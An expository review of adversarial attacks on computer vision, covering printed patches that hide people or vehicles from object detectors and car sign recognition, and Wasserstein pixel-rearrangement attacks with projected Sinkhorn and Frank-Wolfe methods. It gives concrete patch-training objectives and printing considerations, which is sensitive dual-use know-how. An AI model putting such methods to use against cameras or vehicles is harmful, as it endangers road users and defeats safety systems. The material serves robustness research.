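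They compared three versions of the hiding term on new photographs with the same random changes. Recall below is the share of people the detector still found at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| What the patch lowers | Recall |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 87.14% |
| Probability of "person" | 77.58% |
| Objectness times probability of "person" | 39.31% |
| Objectness | 26.46% |

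The 100% results from Thys and colleagues using the detector's own boxes as the correct answers, so the table doesn't show how many people YOLOv2 would have missed without a patch. The best patch had an attack success rate of about 74%, meaning it hid that share of the people the detector had found. A square of noise hid about 13%, so the trained pattern accounts for most of the effect.

Lowering the probability of "person" worked only slightly better than noise. It tends to leave a box that another class can take over, which changes the label without hiding anyone. When Thys and colleagues lowered the product of objectness and the probability of "person", one of their patches came to look like a teddy bear, and that class seemed to overpower "person". Lowering objectness removes the box whatever its class. The remaining failures came mostly from patches that were off the centre of the body,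 understandably, since training had placed them only at the centre. Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and found that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate for it.

### Hiding objects the patch does not touch

A person can hold a cardboard square, but an attacker can't easily attach one to every car and pedestrian on a street. Lee and Kolter wanted one patch that would suppress detections all over the picture. They dropped DPatch's false list and raised the detector's loss on the real one:

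$$\arg\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ t\sim T}\big[J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),y)\big]$$

Here h is the detector, J its training loss, y the true boxes and labels, and δ the patch. T is a range of positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels, as in expectation over transformation. Each update is a step of projected gradient descent that keeps every value between 0 and 1:

$$\delta := \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1}]\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),y))\big)$$

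Lee and Kolter suspect that the DPatch loss is weak because its list of objects has only one entry, the patch, which is assigned to a single grid cell. Once the detector recognises the patch there, most of the loss is gone, and the detector can keep reporting everything else with little added loss. With the true list, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses all the objects.

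The patch was trained against YOLOv3 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. It was 80 to 120 pixels a side in a 416 × 416 image, or 4% to 8% of the area, and could appear anywhere in the image. The table gives mAP on the validation images, with valid colours for both patches.

| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch loss | Lee and Kolter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
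| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

When the scores with and without the patch are measured at the same threshold, the patch cuts the detector's score by 75% to 82%. The paper's summary reports a drop from 55.4% to single digits, but that compares the unpatched detector at one threshold with the patched detector at another.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that a patch can hide distant objects. Lee and Kolter placed the patch at random, so it must sometimes have covered part of an object. They also found that the patch drew most of the candidate boxes towards itself, so some of the fall in mAP may come from false boxes, as in the example of the ten invented pedestrians.

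Saha and colleagues designed their test to rule out both explanations. They fixed a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, just under 6% of the picture, near the top left corner, and used only pictures in which no object of the target class overlapped it. They deleted any false boxes at the patch before computing AP. Their attack left objectness alone and lowered the probability of one chosen class at the cells containing its objects. They trained one patch per class on half of the pictures and tested it on the other half, and YOLOv2's mAP fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. In a related test that used a separate patch for each picture, a plain white patch or random noise in the same corner made no difference. A distant patch can hide objects, but the average effect is much smaller than one would expect from Lee and Kolter's figures.

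The drop in AP varied widely between classes. AP for aeroplanes fell from 79% to 30%, while AP for dining tables hardly changed. Saha and colleagues also trained patches on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, where the corner patch lowered AP for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. Relabelling distant objects was harder. When they tried to make the detector label every object in a picture as one chosen class, mAP measured against those false labels rose only from 0 to 18.61%.

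### Why distance does not protect an object

A patch in the corner can affect a pedestrian on the other side of the picture because the detector uses the corner when it scores the pedestrian. YOLO computes features for the whole picture in one pass, and Saha and colleagues note that each prediction at the end of the network draws on the entire image. Training encourages the detector to use that information because surroundings help to identify objects. An aeroplane, for example, is usually against sky or on a runway.

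Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that YOLO detected 30% of the stop signs in their unaltered street photographs, but only 11% after they cropped the photographs to the signs. They concluded that the background supplies information to the detector. Cropping also changes the apparent size of the sign, so this result is suggestive at best.

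In a more direct test, Saha and colleagues rebuilt the later layers of YOLOv2 so that each position there no longer combined information from its neighbours, which shrank the area of the image that each prediction depended on. The corner patches no longer lowered accuracy, with mAP at 59.55% without them and 59.57% with them. But the rebuilt network was 17 points less accurate than the original on clean images. R-CNN, an older detector, was not exposed to this attack because it processed each region separately, but it was slower and less accurate.

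How far away a patch can affect detections depends on the network inside the detector. In the version of Faster R-CNN that Ren and colleagues built on VGG-16, each objectness score depends on a square 228 pixels wide. A small patch in one corner of a 1,000-pixel picture can't change the objectness score of an object in the opposite corner. At most, it could produce enough high-scoring boxes to push that object out of the 300 that reach the second stage. Removing duplicates doesn't help the attacker, because it deletes only overlapping boxes. Liu and colleagues' published figures for Faster R-CNN come from a version built on ResNet-101, a much deeper network whose features draw on wider areas of the picture.

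Brown and colleagues' prediction seems to hold for patches that target a classifier, like theirs, but it fails for patches trained against the detector, because the same network computes the features for the patch and for everything around it. Even so, when Lee and Kolter held a printed patch in front of a webcam, it had less effect on objects farther away. When the patch was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant objects, and it never suppressed the ones that YOLOv3 detected with high confidence.

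## Do patches work on real cameras and current models?

Neither Thys and colleagues nor Lee and Kolter reported how often their printed patches worked. Most of the success rates so far come from patches that researchers pasted into image files, usually with full access to the model under attack. Someone attacking a real camera may be unable to edit its images or access the model. Later researchers measured how much of the effect survives printing and filming, and tested patches on detectors and cars that the patches were not trained on.

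### What printing and filming remove

Printing, scene lighting, the camera's lens and its sensor each change a printed patch before it reaches the model, whereas a patch inserted into an image file reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it.

Printers can't make every colour that a screen can. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this limitation while designing roof decals to hide vehicles from a drone's camera. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, where 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid on average.

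An attacker can allow for this by restricting the patch to colours the printer can make. The non-printability score that Thys and colleagues used does this roughly, but attackers usually compute it from a generic list of colours instead of measuring their own printer. Shrestha and colleagues trained one patch with an evenly spaced set of digital colours and another with a printer's measured colours. They kept all 17 other recorded settings the same and repeated the comparison from three random starting points. The measured colours clearly strengthened the patch against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and weakened it against two of four detectors. Printable colours therefore don't necessarily make a patch weaker. The particular hues mattered more than how vivid they were.

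Distance is harder to overcome. The number of pattern pixels that fall within one camera pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where R is the number of pixels across the pattern, s is its printed width, and g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. The decal had 256 pixels across 2 metres, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm, so ρ was 7.17. The whole decal filled about 36 by 36 pixels of the photograph, which reduces 65,536 pattern pixels to about 1,300. The attacker can blur the patch during training so that it relies on coarse shapes, but training can't bring back the lost detail. A larger print would help, except that a vehicle's roof has only so much flat space.

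A flat patch also looks narrower from the side, with only 34% of its full width visible at 70 degrees from straight on. Expectation over transformation can include tilted views and brightness changes, and Shrestha and colleagues also randomly varied the gloss and reflectance of the printed surface. But Athalye and colleagues found that preparing for a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the image, and a patch has a fixed area.

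Passers-by, branches or the edge of the picture may also cut off part of a patch. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prepared for this by blanking out a random square of the patch during training, so that its effect would not depend on one spot. Leaving this step out changed the detectors' mAP by at most about one point, but nothing covered the patches in those tests. Simulations can easily leave out motion. Shrestha and colleagues' virtual camera stood still for every picture, so none of their images had motion blur.

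### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

Any sticker hides part of the car it is on, so a detector will sometimes miss the car whatever the sticker shows. To isolate the effect of the patch's pattern, Shrestha and colleagues pasted an ordinary design of the same size onto the same vehicles and subtracted its success rate from the patch's. They call the difference the net success rate. They tested on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles not used in training. The table gives the results for the patch limited to the evenly spaced digital colours, which did slightly better against the detectors in this run than the one limited to the measured colours.

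| Detector | Patch | Ordinary design | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

For three of the four detectors, more than half of the patch's apparent success came from having any sticker on the roof, whatever its pattern. Even RetinaNet, which the patch was trained to fool, missed only 1.9% more vehicles because of the pattern. But the patch made one segmentation model, DeepLabv3, fail on 66.7% of the vehicles it had found, compared with 17.3% for the ordinary design. So a patch that is nearly harmless to one kind of model can still be a serious threat to another.

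They also printed decals, stuck them to die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. Small models are a fair substitute in one respect. The length of an object in a photograph is

$$L_{px}=\frac{fL}{d}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, L is the object's real length and d is its distance from the camera. Dividing L and d by the same number leaves the result unchanged, so a small model photographed from close up fills as many pixels as a real car seen from a drone.

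None of the printed decals worked. Zero successes in a small test is weak evidence, though, and Shrestha and colleagues calculated how weak. If an attack never succeeds in n trials, the highest true success rate that is still plausible at confidence level 1 − α is

$$p_{max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

The upper limit on the printed decals' success rate was 13.3%, which is what 21 failures in 21 trials would give at the usual 95% confidence level. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the decals could have worked as well as the simulation predicted and still produced this result by chance.

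### A good digital patch can be a poor printed one

An attacker who wants to hide a parked car from an overhead camera can put an adversarial patch on its roof or on the ground around it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared both placements against YOLOv3, which they had retrained to find cars in overhead photographs. They trained both patches to lower the highest objectness score in the picture, with the same two terms for printable colours and smoothness that Thys and colleagues used. The printed roof patch was about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The ground patch was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, around three sides of the car.

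In the digital test, the researchers measured how much the patch lowered each car's objectness score relative to its original value. They couldn't do this for printed patches because they had no photographs of the same moment with and without the patch. Instead, they divided the average score with the patch by the average without it. A ratio of 0.2 means the patched average was a fifth of the unpatched one.

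| Patch | Fall in objectness, digital | mAP, digital | Objectness ratio, printed, side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22% | – |
| Random pattern on roof | 29.06% | 20.01% | – |
| Random pattern around car | 20.65% | 27.28% | – |
| Trained, on roof | 72.59% | 5.98% | 0.197 to 0.343 |
| Trained, around car | 85.51% | 7.46% | 0.429 and 0.748 |

The ground strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch in the digital test, but the roof patch worked better when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which a person laying out paper on a street can't reproduce. The roof patch is fixed to the car and moves with it.

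If a detector initially gives the car a score of 0.9 and ignores anything below 0.5, a ratio of 0.343 lowers the score to 0.31 and the detector misses the car, while a ratio of 0.748 lowers it only to 0.67 and the car is still detected.

The reversal is less clear than it looks. The roof patch was already slightly better by mAP in the digital test, so the digital and printed tests disagree only on objectness. The printed strips also had only two results, both with a stationary car in sunlight. Woo and Lee's table of printed results cites an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which tested printed patches for hiding cars from aerial cameras. The printed figures may therefore come from that paper, so they should not count as independent confirmation of its results.

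In the same table, the ratios for the roof patch on the side street, where the camera was about 40 metres up, were 0.343 and 0.286 on moving cars and between 0.197 and 0.285 on stationary ones. In a car park, with a drone at about 60 metres, the ratio was 0.208 in shade but 0.509 and 0.746 in sun. These ratios come from different cars, so the sun may not account for the whole difference.

Woo and Lee also added simulated rain, snow and fog to the training pictures to prepare their patches for bad weather. They concluded that this did not help and could make the attack worse, because it lowered objectness less. But in all six comparisons, the patch trained with weather left the detector with a lower mAP than the patch trained without it, so an attacker who wants the detector to miss cars would probably do better to include weather in training. On the roof, for example, mAP fell to 4.10% with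 weather training and 5.98% without.

The smoothness results are easier to interpret. With no smoothness term, the ground patch lowered objectness by only 33%, even in the digital test. A moderate weight increased the reduction to about 80%, but a very heavy one brought it down to 47% because it flattened the pattern to almost a single colour.

### Detectors the attacker did not train on

An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses has to train the patch on other detectors and hope that it transfers. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve transfer with AdvAD, which trains one patch on several detectors at once and adjusts how much each counts. They trained it on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using the Inria pedestrian photographs, and also tested it on SSD, a one-stage detector not used in training. The table gives mAP on COCO with a patch at the centre of each object. AdvPatch is an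 earlier method that they trained on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey square | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
| AdvPatch | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| AdvAD | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |
| AdvAD's method, trained on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09% | 33.87% | 21.00% |

SSD is the only test of transfer, since AdvAD had access to the other two detectors. The patch cut SSD's mAP from 56.89% to 32.08%, about five points lower than with AdvPatch. Training on SSD itself cut mAP to 21.00%, about 11 points lower than the transferred patch did. Removing the adaptive weighting, which the paper presents as a main contribution, raised mAP by less than half a point on every detector.

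These figures are weak evidence of how well patches would work on roads, because COCO is a collection of everyday photographs and a real attacker can't put a patch on every object in view. Zhu and colleagues placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones outdoors. They describe the printed patches as consistently successful, but they published only pictures of the results, not success rates.

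Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *PADetBench*, testing 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, because researchers can't repeat an outdoor test with exactly the same sun, shadows and camera angle. For every attack, they generated 7,200 pictures covering the same combinations of three objects, ten kinds of weather, five distances, sixteen viewing directions and three locations. Their main measure was recall, and they defined the attack success rate as the proportional fall in recall, so a drop from 90% to 45% would count as 50%.

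Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on people reduced it by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues think the difference comes from shape. Many of the vehicle attacks were designed for the whole three-dimensional body, so part of the pattern is visible from any side. Most attacks on people used a flat patch, which works only from certain angles. The strongest vehicle attack, a camouflage called ACTIVE, reached success rates above 70%, while other vehicle attacks stayed below 20%. But covering a whole car takes longer than attaching a decal, and the covering is harder to remove.

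Most of the attacks struggled against detectors that were recent in 2024, including newer YOLO versions and RTMDet, and did worse than their original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues suggest this may be because the newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark covers harder conditions. However, they found that the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the most robust.

The benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because Lian and colleagues used each pattern as its designers had made it, without retraining it for each of the 48 detectors. That makes it a good test of how well published patterns transfer, but it doesn't test the detectors against adaptive attacks. In the other direction, the simulator doesn't model printing, so the results may overstate how well the patterns would work once printed.

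### Patches on production cars

In a car's traffic-sign recognition system, software around the detector decides what to show the driver, and it may use many pictures of the same sign. An attack that fools the detector in one picture can therefore fail against the whole system.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs, altered in ways people would be less likely to notice, could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving. The attack was black-box, and the paper described it as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

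A broader test produced a much lower success rate. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested sign-hiding attacks from earlier academic papers on four production cars. Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, both on the same car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

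The researchers found that three of the four cars remember signs. Once such a car has detected a sign, it doesn't need to keep detecting it in every later picture. A hiding attack then has to work for the whole approach, and its success in a single picture can be very misleading. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 95% of pictures, the car takes 60 usable pictures as it approaches, and one detection is enough. If the pictures were independent of each other, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be

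$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

or less than 5%. Pictures taken moments apart are actually similar, so a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next, and the true chance would be higher. A system might also wait for several detections before it accepts a sign, which would help the attacker. The researchers devised success measures for the whole system to take this memory into account.

Memory does not fully explain the low success rate. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that an attack fooled had it. With only four cars, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from detectors unlike the ones the attackers trained on.

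Memory should help an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there. If the detector mistakes the fake for a real sign in only 1% of pictures, the same rough calculation gives a 45% chance that it does so at least once in 60. A car that stores the first false detection would keep showing the sign. Making the car accept signs more quickly therefore protects it from hiding attacks but leaves it more exposed to creation attacks.

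### How seriously to take the threat

Zhu and colleagues write that physical patches "pose severe risks", and Woo and Lee call them a realistic security threat. But Hartnett and colleagues, cited by Shrestha and colleagues, tested printed patches on overhead detectors and found the attack substantially harder than earlier work had suggested. They concluded that the real threat may be lower.

The better evidence suggests that downloading and printing a published patch is unlikely to work. These patches usually failed on production cars, and most did worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Papers that report strong results often use easier tests, such as pasting the patch into images digitally or attacking the detector it was trained on, or they measure a fall in confidence that may not hide the object.

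We can infer much less from this evidence about an attacker who can practise on the target. The reported tests in the four-car study used existing attacks, and apparently nobody retrained a patch against a car's own software until it worked. By Carlini and colleagues' standard for defences, surviving existing attacks is weak evidence of security. Attackers can also sometimes realistically get the access they need to practise. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* points out that an attacker may know that a system uses an open-source detector, or may be able to obtain a closed one and reverse-engineer it.

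## How does a Wasserstein attack move brightness between pixels?

A Wasserstein attack moves brightness between pixels, and its budget limits the total amount moved, weighted by the distance it travels. A patch attack instead covers part of a scene and leaves the rest unchanged. Wong and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein threat model in 2019. Blurring a picture, rotating it slightly or shifting it sideways rearranges brightness in much the same way. The attacks below all have full access to the network and edit the image file directly, so their changes don't have to survive being printed or photographed.

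### The cheapest rearrangement

Take two pictures x and z, written as lists of pixel values, and scale each so that its values add up to 1. A transport plan Π is a table with a row and a column for every pixel, where the entry Π_ij is the amount of brightness that goes from pixel i to pixel j. Moving one unit from i to j costs C_ij, usually the straight-line distance between them in pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into z:

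$$\mathcal{W}(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j$$

The first condition requires every pixel to send out exactly the brightness it had. It can send some to itself, which adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance. The second requires every pixel to receive exactly the brightness it has in z. In colour pictures, brightness may move only within its own colour channel.

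Shifting the row of pixels (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) one pixel to the right gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Two amounts of brightness, 0.5 each, move one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A norm instead measures how much the value at each pixel changes, and here two pixels change by 0.5.

Now spread the brightness evenly, so that every pixel holds one sixth. For a single row there is a shortcut, which Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use for heartbeat recordings. Keep a running total of the brightness from the left in each picture, and add up the absolute differences between the totals:

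$$\mathcal{W}(x,z)=\sum_{i}\Big|\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}z_j\Big|$$

The running totals are 1/2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the original and 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6, 1 for the grey row. The differences are 1/3, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which add up to 2.0, although no pixel changes by more than 1/3.

Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, an attacker could erase the pattern completely but could not shift it by one pixel. A Wasserstein budget of 1.0 allows the shift but not the erasure, which is closer to how a person would judge the two changes.

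The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x is the set of images within Wasserstein distance ε of x. Because the pixel values add up to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the total brightness by one pixel, or 5% of it by two.

An attacker can use the same Wasserstein budget to change every colour value slightly or a few values a lot. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values of 0.5, which gives a total brightness of 1,536. A radius of 0.005 therefore allows 7.68 units to move by one pixel. The attacker could take 0.005 from every second value and add it to its neighbour, which changes each value by little more than 1/255. They could also empty 15 values into their neighbours, which changes 30 values by 0.5, far outside any L-infinity limit that researchers normally use.

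### Making the projection affordable

Wong and colleagues attacked networks with PGD, and the hard part here is the projection. If w is the picture after a gradient step, the attacker has to find

$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf{1}=x,\quad \Pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}=z,\quad \langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\varepsilon$$

where ⟨Π, C⟩ is the total cost of the plan. The unknowns include the whole plan, which for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. For one channel of a 224 by 224 picture it has 2.5 billion. PGD has to solve this again after every step.

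They used two shortcuts. The first lets each pixel send brightness only to the 5 by 5 square around it, which cuts the plan to 25 entries per pixel. Any picture the attacker finds this way is still inside the ball, but they can no longer find pictures that need longer moves. The second adds an entropy term to the quantity being minimised:

$$\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

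The sum is lowest when the plan spreads brightness evenly over many entries, and the constant γ sets how much that counts. The answer is only approximate, but the best plan now has a simple form. Writing λ for 1/γ,

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j}$$

The attacker needs one number α for each sending pixel, one number β for each receiving pixel, and a single ψ, which acts as a price on distance. They find these by updating each in turn:

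1. Set α so that every pixel sends out exactly the brightness it started with:

$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1}$$

2. Set β so that the brightness arriving at pixel j equals the value of the projected picture there, z_j = w_j − β_j/λ. With Λ as the Lambert function, which returns the number u for which u·eᵘ equals its input, this gives

$$\beta_j=\lambda w_j-\Lambda\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big)$$

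3. Raise ψ if the plan costs more than ε, and lower it, though never below zero, if the plan costs less.

The updates repeat until the values converge. Alternately matching the brightness that pixels send and receive is called Sinkhorn iteration, so Wong and colleagues named their method projected Sinkhorn.

### The first results

On CIFAR-10, the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. Wong and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training, and the resulting network kept 76% accuracy at the same radius.

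They also attacked a network trained to be certifiably robust to L-infinity changes, and its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%. The 61% is empirical robustness against one attack, because the certificate doesn't cover Wasserstein changes. It covers only pictures in which every value changes by no more than a small limit, and the attacker who empties 15 pixels breaks that limit with a twentieth of this budget.

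The result suggests that training for L-infinity certificates makes a network less sensitive in general but greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy. This evidence is weaker if the attack is weak. An attack that spreads many faint changes over the picture is close to what the network was trained to resist, while one that makes a few large changes would be a harder test. Two groups soon found that projected Sinkhorn was weak. Their CIFAR-10 results cover only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so the 61% figure has not been checked against their stronger attacks.

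### Most of the budget went unused

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the projection without a network. They generated two random 20 by 20 pixel images at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would land on the edge of the ball, at 0.5, but Projected Sinkhorn landed between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on γ. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but Projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

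The entropy term causes this because it favors plans that spread brightness around, even when the moves cancel out. In the six-pixel row, suppose the first two pixels each send 0.1 units of brightness to the other. Both still hold 0.5, so the picture has not changed, but the swap has used 0.2 of the budget. The plan includes many moves like this, which use up budget without changing the picture.

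A small gradient step therefore achieves almost nothing, because the next projection pulls the picture back towards the centre of the ball. Wu and colleagues had to use very large steps for projected Sinkhorn to make progress. Large steps help because they put the picture far outside the ball, where the distance term outweighs the entropy term and the projection is more accurate. Lowering γ also makes the projection more accurate, but the numbers overflow if γ is too low. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original attack used an average of 0.11 of its 0.5 budget.

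The same flaw explains why the perturbations traced the outlines of objects in the picture, as Wong and colleagues had noticed. With a large entropy term, each pixel spreads its brightness evenly over its neighbours. In flat areas these exchanges cancel, but along an edge the light side loses brightness to the dark side, so the edges show up. When Wu and colleagues computed the attack accurately, it changed only a few pixels and the outlines disappeared. Increasing the entropy term brought the outlines back.

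Their own attack searches directly for the plan Π that raises the network's loss the most, and the brightness that plan delivers to each pixel forms the adversarial picture. Projecting a plan is easier than projecting a picture because it requires finding only one unknown number, the penalty on distance. For any penalty, the attacker can work out separately how each pixel sends out its brightness. If the total brightness moved times distance exceeds the limit, they raise the penalty, and otherwise they lower it, halving the range of possible penalties each time. Fifteen rounds were usually enough for an exact answer.

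They also used the Frank-Wolfe method to build a faster version that needs no projection. At each step it finds the plan inside the budget that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves the current plan part of the way towards it. A mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the picture stays inside the ball.

The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the radius in the original experiments. Wong and colleagues trained the second network against their own attack.

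| Attack | Ordinary network | Wong and colleagues' trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.76% | 81.68% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, original γ | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smallest γ that ran | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.7% | 41.2% |
| PGD with exact projection | 3.4% | 42.2% |

The ordinary network's 3.4% is about what the first attack achieved only at a radius of 0.1. The trained network, which had seemed to lose almost no accuracy at this radius, got fewer than half of the pictures right. It still did much better than the ordinary network, so the training did help.

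On MNIST, training against projected Sinkhorn, a weak attack, left the network more vulnerable to a stronger one. The network that Wong and colleagues trained kept 86.5% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn at a radius of 0.5, but only 0.6% under the exact attack. Even at a radius of 0.1, it kept only 1.1% under the exact attack, while an ordinary network kept 63.4%.

Wu and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet, apparently the first Wasserstein attack on images of that size. At a radius of 0.005, their attack cut accuracy from 72% to 7%, while the best setting of projected Sinkhorn cut it only to 38.1%. They used only 100 images, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be chance.

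When they trained new networks on the Frank-Wolfe attack, the CIFAR-10 network was 82.57% accurate on unaltered pictures and 56.8% accurate under their strongest attack at a radius of 0.005. The MNIST network was 59.7% accurate at a radius of 0.5. They trained it at a radius of 0.3 because training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5.

### Pixels brighter than white

In a Wasserstein attack, if several neighbours send brightness to a pixel that is already white, its value rises above 1, the maximum for an image. Clipping the value back to 1 removes brightness, so the original and altered images no longer have the same total and the Wasserstein distance between them is undefined. Small-norm attacks don't have this problem. In an L-infinity attack, for example, clipping moves the pixel closer to its original value, so the image stays in the ball.

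The attack often pushed pixels above the brightness limit. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, the exact attack produced pixels as bright as 4.1, and in the worst picture 16% of the brightness was above the limit. Wu and colleagues therefore added a final projection that caps the brightness each pixel may receive. The cap weakened their attack, raising the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy at a radius of 0.1 from 42.6% to 63.4%. The figures in the table above include the cap for their two attacks but not for projected Sinkhorn, the older method. This slightly favours projected Sinkhorn, but it was still the weaker attack.

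The cap also exposed a weakness in the Frank-Wolfe version of the attack. Against the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained, accuracy under the capped attack rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. A larger radius allows every image that a smaller one does, so an effective attack shouldn't leave accuracy higher as the radius grows. The increase means the attack is failing to find adversarial images within its reach, and it isn't evidence that the network is robust.

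### Dimming a picture for free

The definition itself was also mistaken, because scaling each picture so that its values add up to 1 removes all information about its overall brightness. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that dividing every pixel by 30 doesn't change the scaled picture, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the dimmed version is zero. When they dimmed the MNIST test pictures this way, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them.

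A thirtyfold dimming turns white into a grey of about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, which most people would see as black. The network can hardly be blamed for missing a nearly invisible digit, but the example shows a flaw in the threat model. If an almost black picture counts as zero distance from the original, no useful classifier can be robust at any radius.

Wong and colleagues' attack never exploited the gap, because it multiplied each picture by its original total after the projection. Hu and colleagues wrote the same condition into the definition:

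$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \mathcal{W}(x,x')\le\varepsilon,\ \ \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\ \ 0\le x'\le 1\}$$

The L1 norm of a picture is the sum of its pixel values, so the second condition keeps total brightness fixed. The third keeps every pixel value within the range an image file can store.

They also measured the effect of clipping. The original attack usually used less than half of its budget, so it rarely left the ball even after clipping. When they paired a stronger attack with the same projection and clipping, the images were 50% over budget on average and in some cases more than 200% over. An attack that exceeds its budget makes a network look less robust than it is. They fixed this by enforcing the cap on pixel values within the Sinkhorn updates, which adds one variable per pixel. This increased the running time on the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78, but starting each projection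 from the previous one's final values reduced it to 38.

### A stronger step

Once their projection respected the budget, Hu and colleagues made the gradient step much larger, so that a single pixel could gain up to 6% of the picture's total brightness in one step. They also stepped along the gradient itself instead of using only its sign, which puts most of the change where it raises the model's loss most.

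They tested both changes on the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained, at what they call a scaled radius of 100. The original attack left the network's accuracy at 82%, the same as on unaltered pictures. Larger steps reduced it to 55%, and larger steps with the full gradient reduced it to 20%.

Comparing that radius with the others takes care because Hu and colleagues multiply each radius by the "per image pixel count", which they don't define. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions and 3,072 colour values, so a scaled radius of 100 could mean 0.098 or 0.033. The second is probably right, although the first would match the original experiments. Sample output on their code page, *improved wasserstein* (2020), shows 59.8% accuracy at a radius of 0.005. The output doesn't name the network, but the figure fits the published results if the count is 3,072.

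They also scale each colour channel separately to add up to 1, then sum the three channels' distances. Moving 10% of the brightness in every channel by one pixel therefore gives a distance of 0.3, compared with 0.1 under Wong and colleagues' definition. After both conversions, a scaled radius of 100 is about 0.011 on the original scale.

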